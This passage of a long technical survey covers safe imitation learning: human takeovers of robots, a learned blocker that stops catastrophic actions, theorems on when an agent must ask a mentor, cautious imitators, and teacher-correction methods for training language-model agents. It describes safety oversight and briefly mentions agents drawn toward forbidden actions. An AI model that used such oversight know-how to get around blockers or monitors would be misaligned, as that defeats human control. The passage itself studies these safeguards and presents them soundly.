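Takeovers also become rarer as training proceeds. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a robot by drawing a line or a target point on its camera image, or by giving it a rough direction. After two or three rounds of training, the average number of interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47 for three policies on a bread-inserting task, and from 2.86 to 1.60 for one of those policies across three tasks. Fewer takeovers are the purpose of the training, but they also mean that each further hour of supervision produces less data. If the delivery robot needs a takeover of 20 decisions once in ten deliveries, it collects 1,000 new labels in 25 days. If it needs one only once in a hundred deliveries, collecting that many takes 250 days. The benefit of each correction can shrink too. In Zhu and colleagues' marker task, the first 50 corrections brought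 a gain of 55 percentage points, and the next 50 brought a gain of 5.

Su and colleagues suggest using the rate of takeovers to decide whether to collect more data. They collected data for one garment after another, and the later ones needed less, from 21.9 hours for shirts down to 3.0 for towels. A falling rate is a reasonable sign of progress if the supervisor stays equally attentive, but it could also mean that the supervisor has come to trust the robot more. Occasional staged swerves, like those used to measure reaction time, would help to tell which explanation is right.

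The engineer can fill some of the gap by staging bad situations, as Liufu and colleagues did. Average success under disturbance across two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, was 30% with 50 staged recoveries per task, 65% with 100, and 75% with 200. An operator can misplace a gripper or crumple a towel as often as necessary and show the robot what to do next. This doesn't work for a fall down the stairwell, because the robot can't recover once it has gone over the edge.

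## Preventing every catastrophe during learning

A fall down the stairwell can end the delivery robot's training for good, so somebody has to block a dangerous action before the robot takes it. A person can do that for a few hours, but trial-and-error learning can take millions of decisions. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a program could take over from the person.

### A person first, then a blocker

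The agents learned three Atari games by reinforcement learning. For about the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers checked every action before it reached the game. If an action would have caused a catastrophe, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A program recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether the researcher had blocked it.

The team then used these records to train a *blocker*, a classifier that predicts which actions the supervisor would stop. The blocker replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of training. Since missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless action, an engineer can start with a blocker that stops far too many actions and relax it until the agent can learn the task.

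In each game, the researchers chose one outcome to count as a catastrophe:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the person and the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

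Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, but the agent still died once in every 10,000 frames because the blocker made errors in states unlike its training examples.

All three catastrophes were *locally avoidable*, meaning the agent could still prevent them at the last moment by changing course. A fall down the stairs is locally avoidable if the robot still has room to brake. It is not if the robot set out with a worn brake, because no action will stop it once it reaches the stairs. A blocker would have to detect that danger before the robot left the shop. Saunders and colleagues expected their method to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes and tested it only on those.

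The blocker also had to stay on permanently. When the researchers trained agents with large penalties for catastrophes but no blocking after the first phase, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties for going there, so its network can lose what it learned about avoiding it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions when the researchers switched off learning and had it always take its most probable action.

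The Pong blocker worked equally well on agents with a different design, and even on one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. One blocker can therefore protect several versions of a policy, at least when the catastrophe is as simple as moving a paddle into the wrong zone.

### What the supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time that a person has to spend watching:

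$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person takes per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the blocker trained on 120 examples. This gives $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

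Oversight took this little human time only because the agent attempted catastrophes so often at first. After 200,000 frames, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If it had started at that rate, a human would have had to watch around the clock for about 110 days to collect 120 examples. The researchers estimated that oversight would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to explore many rooms to find all the ledges it could fall from.

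Under this formula, the blocker takes longer to train when the robot starts with a safer cloned policy, because there are fewer attempted catastrophes to use as examples. Suppose the delivery robot heads for the stairs once in ten deliveries, or once in 10,000 decisions. At half a second per decision, collecting 120 examples takes 167 hours of watching. If better demonstrations reduce the attempts to one in a hundred deliveries, it takes 1,667 hours.

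Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes on purpose. The driver could put the robot on a short tether and steer it towards the stairs 120 times, which might take an afternoon. But the blocker would learn only about the approaches the driver thought of. They also suggest having the person watch only when the agent is near danger. If ten decisions in each delivery are close to the stairwell, this reduces the 167 hours to less than two. A floor plan is enough to decide when to watch for stairs, but it doesn't help with a child or a gate left open. Any program that decides when to call the person must never miss a new danger, which is nearly as hard as blocking the danger itself.

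### Why some agents can never stop asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, neither a better blocker nor a more patient supervisor can prevent every catastrophe in every task. The Atari results alone don't settle this question.

In their model, an agent faces a new situation at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. The agent never finds out how risky an action was, so the mentor's answers are its only source of information. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. By the theorem, if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the mentor always avoids catastrophe but the agent almost never does.

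To see why, suppose that the situation is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the robot's position along a gallery. Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide this range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The safe action varies from section to section without a pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the next.

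If an agent takes a million steps and asks 10,000 questions across 100,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. If the slope of the risk is 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000, but together these risks reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 32%. With 100 million steps, 100,000 questions and a million sections, the chance falls to about 1 in 77,000.

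There must be far more sections than questions, so that most sections remain unexplored. There must also be far fewer sections than steps, because if the sections are too narrow, the risk can't rise much before the next edge and a wrong action does hardly any harm.

### When asking less is safe

Real drivers follow patterns rather than a separate rule for every centimetre of floor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that an agent can ask its mentor for help less and less often, and still be nearly as safe as the mentor, if two conditions hold.

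The first is *local generalization*. If the mentor took an action in a similar situation $x'$, taking it in the present situation $x$ must be almost as safe as what the mentor would do now:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on this step, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ is the most the risk can grow per unit of distance between the situations. If $L$ is 0.001 per centimetre, copying what the driver did in a situation two centimetres away adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

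The patternless gallery satisfies this condition, so the condition isn't enough by itself. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules of the form "brake if the edge is closer than some fixed distance" has a VC dimension of 1, while a class that covers every possible patternless gallery has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections.

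Even the braking rule is hard to learn if an opponent picks the situations. The opponent can always put the robot at a distance where the earlier answers don't determine the right action, and force another mistake. The theorem therefore assumes either that no narrow range of situations comes up too often, or that the class has a small *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that accounts for such an opponent.

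The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took *that same action*.
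4. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it carries out the proposed action.

The third step is stricter than checking whether the place looks familiar. Suppose the driver has always braked at the top of the stairs, but a candidate would go at full speed there. The nearest example of full speed is somewhere along the gallery, which is too far away, so the robot asks for help.

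The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. For a million steps and one input dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes. It acts only within 1/10,000 of the input range from a comparable example, so with $L = 1$ each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%. The robot asks for help on about 10% of steps.

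With $n$ input dimensions, the two quantities are of the order of

$$\text{extra risk: } T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{share of steps with a question: } T^{-1/(4n+2)} .$$

Both go to zero as $T$ grows, but extremely slowly in ten dimensions. Over a million steps, the robot still asks for help on 72% of them. It makes only about two mistakes, but the nearest comparable example may be more than a quarter of the range away. Each mistake could therefore be serious, and the extra risk is about 52%. Halving the share of questions would take about four trillion times as many steps.

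These figures are worst-case upper bounds, so an actual robot might do much better. They also assume that the robot starts with no knowledge. A robot with a good set of demonstrations wouldn't have to explore the whole range of situations by asking.

### Getting the meals delivered too

A delivery robot can avoid every fall by never leaving the shop, but then it delivers nothing. In the later paper with the Heaven-or-Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions. They compare a run by the agent with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent's first action sends it to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the comparison counts all the reward the agent misses from then on.

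The proof needs no separate method for earning reward. The agent never observes the risks, so its behaviour can't depend on what people count as a catastrophe. A safety guarantee must therefore hold at once for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, even one chosen afterwards. People could count "still at the shop after ten minutes" as a catastrophe, so the robot that never leaves would not meet the guarantee.

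Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that measure how far an action moves the agent away from the states the mentor would reach. An agent that is safe under all of them visits nearly the same states as the mentor, so it earns nearly the same reward. Their bound limits the shortfall in total reward to at most $T+1$ times the extra risk. The extra risk shrinks as runs get longer, so the shortfall per step also shrinks.

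The new analysis also reduces the number of questions. Their share is now of the order of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and so is the average shortfall in reward. For a million steps, which is 1,000 deliveries:

| Input dimensions | Steps with a question, 2024 bound | Steps with a question, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 960 | 99.6% | 99.3% |

In exchange, the bound on extra risk is slightly weaker than before, at 3.2% instead of 1% for one dimension.

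The last row treats each pixel of ALVINN's small camera image as a dimension. A robot that measured similarity this way would ask for help at nearly every step. But if only its position, distance from the wall and heading matter, three dimensions are enough. The algorithm can work without these three numbers as long as it can reliably calculate how similar two situations are.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent observes the full state, knows the class of policies that contains the mentor's, and measures similarity perfectly. Tracking all the candidate policies also takes a lot of computation. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a robot that would fall once a year under its human driver may fall as often under the algorithm.

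The model also assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens, but a person needs time to react. The delivery robot can satisfy this assumption by stopping while it waits, as long as it asks early enough to brake.

### Can an agent tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

No perfect measure of similarity exists for camera images, so engineers use substitutes, such as the policy's uncertainty. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several of these in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right.

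The agent could get its next action from a second program trained on the new levels. In some tests it did so when its own choice of action was uncertain, according to five measures of uncertainty. In others, it did so when a separate network detected an anomaly in the image or in the agent's internal features. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

Every method did better than no help, but the agents that asked when uncertain mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments produced questions early enough for the answers to be useful. It worked clearly better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as the anomaly detector.

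Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal features didn't represent the coin at all, because running to the right had always been enough in training. The information was in the image, though. When the researchers trained a program on the test levels to decide when to ask, it asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when the coin was absent. It also did far better than any of the other methods.

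The delivery robot could overlook an open stairwell gate in the same way, because a clone trained only on closed gates can learn to imitate the expert without representing the gate.

A larger comparison suggests that no existing method solves this. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tried 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agents couldn't practise with the expert beforehand and faced unfamiliar tasks in the tests.

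No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues think the methods were limited by the simple kinds of decision rule they considered. These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume that the agent measures similarity correctly, but they make that assumption the weakest part of the argument for a real robot.

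### Acting only where plausible experts agree

An agent can also decide when to ask the expert without measuring similarity. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps many models of the expert and acts by itself only to the extent that the plausible ones agree.

The imitator gives every model a starting weight. Whenever the expert acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, as in Bayesian statistics. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the engineer chooses.

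For each action, the imitator uses the *lowest* probability that any model in the top set gives it:

$$\pi^i(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top set}} \pi'(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a) .$$

If the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the expert.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a pram, and no recording contains one. Two models of the driver fit the recordings equally well:

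| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Pass on the right | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Straight on | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the driver | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions and drives into the pram one time in ten. The cautious imitator never does, because one plausible model is enough to rule the action out.

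*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging has this fault in general. In a new situation, an open-minded imitator must give some probability to actions the expert would never take, because it has no evidence against them. This is especially dangerous when another program pursues a reward with the imitator as its safety limit, because that program can seek out exactly those actions.

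The cautious imitator's main protection comes from taking the minimum. As long as the correct model of the expert is in the top set, the imitator can't give an action a higher probability than the expert would, so the robot will never turn towards the stairs if the driver never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. They also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero over time. Both results hold even if the environment doesn't reset after a failure, whereas earlier theory of imitation had always assumed that it does.

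They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent specifies four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. A client may want a feature always, two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Three clients with four features each give $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models of the agent. A client leaves once the recommendations make it 100 times more likely that the imitator is following some other pattern of preferences. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without one.

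In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the travel agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. It asked on 1.5% of all steps, but on about 4% of the steps that contained a request, since most steps contained none.

The example favours the method because the list of models is certain to include the right one and the clients' requests don't depend on earlier recommendations. Nobody can write a list that is sure to contain an exact model of a human driver, and Cohen and colleagues consider it infeasible in many settings to assume that the list includes the right model. If the correct model is missing, every remaining model might predict an action the driver would never take, and the robot would take it without asking.

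Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult. It should be well below the correct model's starting weight, which the engineer has to guess. With a smaller $\alpha$, the imitator considers more models, so it is safer but asks more questions. The formal limit on the number of questions grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$, so it is far too loose to predict a number close to the 487 in the example.

The guarantee is also much weaker for accidents the expert occasionally causes than for ones the expert never causes. In a run of 1,000 decisions with four possible actions, only two equally weighted candidate models, and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound on the robot's probability of an accident falls below 100% only if the expert's own probability is below about 1 in $10^{5400}$. The robot may be far safer than this bound implies, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

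Unlike the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, this imitator cannot tell when a disagreement between its models is harmless. It still queries the expert if the models differ only on whether the driver passes the pram on the left or the right. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also note that the exact method takes too much computation to run on realistic problems, so nobody has been able to test it at scale.

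### When nobody can answer

At night there may be no driver to ask, so the robot's only cautious option is to stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a clone that does this in a building it hasn't trained in. It needs complete demonstrations from the old building, but from the new one it needs only recordings of what the expert saw, not what the expert did. These could be video of somebody driving the robot through the building, with no record of the joystick.

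The training algorithm first finds all the policies that fit the demonstrations. It picks one to control the robot and a small group of the others as *validators*. The robot stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

A small group of validators is enough. Suppose a program draws 99 validators and one extra policy at random from the same pool. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the chance that the extra one disagrees before any validator does is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues extend this argument from a random extra policy to any policy in the pool, including the true expert's. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the route or the number of policies in the pool.

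For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, they prove that the robot rarely stops in the old building and rarely does worse than the expert before it stops in the new one. With $n$ recordings of each kind, both rates are on the order of $\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ if the cost of a run doesn't grow with its length. For a million candidate policies and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about 4%. The guarantee weakens gradually if no policy in the pool matches the expert exactly, which is a more realistic assumption than the one Cohen and colleagues make. But the guarantee covers only what happens before the robot stops, so in a building very different from the old one, the robot might stop outside every lift and deliver nothing.

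A robot that stops whenever it is unsure never finds out whether it could have continued. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study how much an agent can safely learn by itself. At each step, their agent either does nothing, which always gives a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations. The policy can gain a reward of at most 1 per step, but its losses have no limit.

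They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step, whatever it observes, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe place to begin.

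Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely if similar situations have similar outcomes. Suppose the policy earns 1 in a familiar situation, and its reward can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance from there. At a distance of 3, its reward is at least −2. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, where the possible loss is tolerable, and stops acting in any part of that region where the policy turns out to do harm. It uses a larger region for longer runs. As with the mentor algorithms, the guarantee becomes very weak when the input has many dimensions.

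This approach works only if doing nothing is safe. The delivery robot can usually wait in the gallery until morning, but a drone that stops its motors falls. Stopping can be unsafe even for the delivery robot, for example between lift doors or across a fire exit.

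## Applying the method to language-model agents

A software agent can fail thousands of times during training without breaking anything if engineers run it in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that they can reset. They still have it learn from an expert, mostly because trial and error takes far more computing time.

Suppose the company behind the delivery robot uses a language model to handle complaints about cold soup. The agent looks up the order, reads the robot's log, and issues a refund or writes to the customer. In each *turn*, it writes some reasoning and a command, and the computer returns the result. The expert, called the *teacher*, is usually a stronger language model, and the learner is called the *student*.

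### Transcripts as demonstrations

Engineers first record the teacher's transcripts on many tasks and *fine-tune* the student on them, which means that they continue training a model that has already learned from general text. Let $h_t$ be everything in the transcript before turn $t$: the task, the earlier messages and commands, and the computer's replies. The turn itself is a sequence of *tokens*, or fragments of words, $a_{t,1}, a_{t,2}, \dots$. Fine-tuning minimises

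$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\log \pi(a_{t,j}\mid h_t, a_{t,<j}).$$

The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole turn, so this is the behaviour-cloning objective, with the transcript so far in place of the camera image. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* derives the equivalence, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning behaviour cloning. The computer's replies are part of the input, but the student isn't trained to predict them.

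Engineers often keep only the successful transcripts. For example, a program can check a bug fix by running the software's tests. This filtering removes bad demonstrations, but the student still trains only on situations the teacher reached.

A language model picks each token from a finite list and trains with the log loss, so it meets two of the conditions under which Foster's group showed that longer runs do not make imitation harder. The third condition, that the student can match the expert exactly, is less likely to hold when the student is much smaller than the expert.

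A model that is weaker at solving tasks can be a better teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared student models, each trained on 8,100 successful transcripts from one teacher, with the same tasks for every teacher. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest tasks of the teachers, yet it produced the strongest students at both sizes tested. It remained the best teacher when the comparison left out transcripts with error messages.

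### The agent's own messages become its input

A robot engineer can avoid the copycat problem by leaving past observations out of the policy's input, but a language-model agent needs its history as a record of what it has found out. If the complaints agent misreads the log and notes that the soup arrived on time, that note stays in its input for the rest of the run.

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it has an even chance of completing about $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, that is 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models' per-step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made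 a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, they rewrote the transcripts to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers a model had in its history, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected. This problem is probably smaller for recent agents that reason this way, but reasoning alone doesn't undo earlier mistakes, such as an edit to the wrong file.

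Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the drift in software tasks in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They converted the transcript at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how far the lists from two cloned students were from those of their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. Some of this drift may be harmless, since two agents can fix the same bug in different ways.

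### Letting the teacher finish the run

Lauffer and Deng's group reduce this mismatch with *on-policy expert corrections*. "On-policy" means that the data come from the student's own runs, in this case the first part of each one:

1. The student works on a task until a random turn, drawn evenly from 0 to 30.
2. A program rewrites the transcript in the teacher's format, and the teacher carries on until it submits a solution. Nobody tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns.
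3. The engineers keep the run only if the solution passes the tests, and they discard runs with repetitive loops, such as the same command three times in a row.
4. The student trains on the teacher's turns alone. Its own turns stay in the input but don't count as examples to copy.

In one run, a tool that checks configuration files was ignoring its list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns looking for the bug, mostly reading the same source files in 50-line pieces. The teacher then took over, read the rest of the file, found that the program accepted a single string but not a list, and fixed the bug.

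The main tests used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The student had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and had already trained on 2,000 of the teacher's transcripts.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
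| 961 corrections and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |
| The same, but also copying the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same as the 40.0% mixture, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

With about the same number of transcripts, the student solved 23 more problems when half the demonstrations were replaced with corrections. Training it to copy its own turns as well cancelled nearly the whole gain, much as training on whole recovery runs had ruined the towel-folding robot's performance. For a smaller student with 7 billion parameters, copying its own turns made no difference. Some runs that pass the tests are still not worth copying. Only 3.6% of the large student's runs were repetitive, but leaving them in the training data lowered its performance by 3.6 percentage points.

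### One turn, a few turns or the rest of the run

In the original DAgger, the teacher labels each of the student's turns but doesn't carry out any of the labeled actions. In the configuration-file run, the teacher's first action after taking over was to read the next 50 lines, as the student had been doing all along. On its own, that action would have been a label that taught the student to keep reading.

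A single label can be enough to correct a simple mistake. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) describes a text-based science game in which a student spent ten turns trying to go to and open "outside". The teacher's first command was to open the door to the outside, and the teacher finished the task four turns later.

Lauffer and colleagues give two practical objections to single DAgger labels. First, tests can check a finished bug fix but not one extra turn. Second, training is less efficient. Consecutive teacher turns form one continuous text, so training can use all of them after processing the transcript once. A DAgger label isn't part of that text, because the transcript continues with what the student did instead.

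Single labels are also poor value when a company charges for the teacher's work. The teacher has to read the student's whole transcript before writing its first turn, but a second and third turn don't incur the full charge for that reading again. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found that, on command-line tasks, three teacher turns after each takeover raised the student's score by 7.8 percentage points compared with one turn, for 11% more teacher cost. The same change gained half a point on a question-answering benchmark and 0.75 points in a simulated household, where five turns gained 2.8 points. Both household gains could have been chance. Letting the teacher continue to the end of the task brought no clear further improvement over the longest of these short continuations on any of the three benchmarks.

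The command-line student trained on three-turn continuations also beat the best purely cloned student by 5.4 points, at 83% lower teacher cost. It learned from 1,520 demonstrations and 760 continuations, while the cloned students learned from up to 15,209 demonstrations. The test had only 70 tasks, so the true gain could be between about half a point and 10 points.

Engineers can save more by choosing when the teacher steps in. In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026), the teacher's agreement with the student fell at the first wrong action, regardless of turn number or transcript length. A takeover before that point mostly yields another ordinary demonstration. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore tried calling the teacher only for runs the student had failed. This cut teacher costs by 30% in question answering, with a small loss of accuracy, and by 42% in the simulated household.

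In *PivotOPD* (2026), the teacher reads a finished run, picks out the turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names better actions for the turns that follow. In 78% of failed runs in the same household simulator, at least one of the chosen turns was within one turn of the decisive mistake. The teacher can use the run's outcome to find mistakes, unlike the drone pilot in the forest, who had to recognise them as they happened.

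### Scoring every token the student writes

In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher doesn't write anything. The student completes a run, or part of one, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. For a token $x_j$, the score is

$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(x_j\mid x_{<j}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +0.2. The average of $-r_j$ over the student's own text is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

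The method goes back to *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), which treats the training of a small model by a large one as imitation learning with an expert available on demand. The difference between the models can be measured in several ways. One measure, reverse KL, suits a student too small to match its teacher, because it trains the student to stick to text to which the teacher assigns high probability instead of covering everything the teacher might write. The student must already write adequate text, because the teacher can give little useful feedback on gibberish.

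Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* describes the reverse-KL version above and names DAgger as an inspiration. It compares the method to a chess teacher grading every move, whereas reinforcement learning gives only the game's result. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding tokens.

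On-policy distillation can require much less computation than reinforcement learning. The post cites results from the Qwen3 team, in which reinforcement learning raised a student model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800. But the student answers each mathematics problem in a single turn, so these results are weak evidence about long runs with many turns. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

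### Mixing turns, and a comparison

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, from May 2026, returns to single-turn labels and mixes teacher and student turns at random, as the general version of DAgger does. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. There were five rounds of 512 tasks, and the student trained after each. In a variant modelled on AggreVaTe, the student works alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher completes the run. The results are for 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems:

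| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher transcripts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixed turns (DAgger-style) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The comparison is least fair to reinforcement learning, which trained on 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. Fine-tuning used only the 684 teacher transcripts that passed the tests, whereas mixed-turn training also kept runs with wrong solutions. In a separate test with equal amounts of data, mixed-turn training still beat fine-tuning, by 26% to 19% on a 100-problem subset. In the main comparison, it solved 17 or 18 more problems than on-policy distillation with each student. A gap of that size could be luck with one student, but it is more convincing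 with both.

The method departs from DAgger by having the teacher take most of the turns throughout training. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from then on, whereas DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share to shrink almost to zero. At 60%, the student has about a 1% chance of acting on five given turns in a row, so its mistakes rarely build on each other for long. The data therefore resemble DART's disturbed demonstrations more than runs the student completes alone.

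That may be an advantage at the start, when students that solve about one problem in ten spend most of their solo runs making no progress. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of the 100-problem subset with mixed turns and 13% with on-policy distillation. It is less clear whether long solo stretches help later. The variant with longer stretches did slightly worse than mixed turns, while Lauffer and colleagues got slightly better results from later takeovers (32.6%, against 31% for the earliest).

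A second explanation for the weakness of on-policy distillation is that the student drifts into situations where the teacher's scores are no longer reliable. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists methods that address this by shortening the student's runs, mixing in teacher turns or giving doubtful scores less weight.

*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested part of this explanation by letting the teacher take over in the situations where the two models disagreed most. The teacher could still finish the task from there, but its scores let the student delay. Rereading the robot's log is a plausible next step for the complaints agent, so it gets an acceptable score each time, even if the agent never issues the refund. Ross and Bagnell's car had the same problem, because its actions kept matching the expert's as it fell down the cliff. Students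 trained on the uncorrected scores ran out of turns in about a third of test runs on two benchmarks and in more than half on another, roughly twice as often as students trained on a corrected version.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also found an advantage for written corrections. In the household simulator, a cloned student succeeded in 71.5% of unfamiliar homes. Three-turn continuations raised this to 77.2% with 0.67 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached at most 72.9% in 9.9 hours. On the question-answering benchmark, reinforcement learning needed about five times as much computation as one-turn continuations to reach the same accuracy.

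### A sandbox can be reset, a live system may not

All these methods rely on restarting a run from the middle. To do this, engineers have to restore the computer to its state at that moment, either from a saved copy or by replaying the earlier commands, as *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) specifies. Robots have no equivalent way to restore the objects around them. Zhu and colleagues could move their robot's hand back to where it was five seconds earlier, but they couldn't do the same for the marker it was turning.

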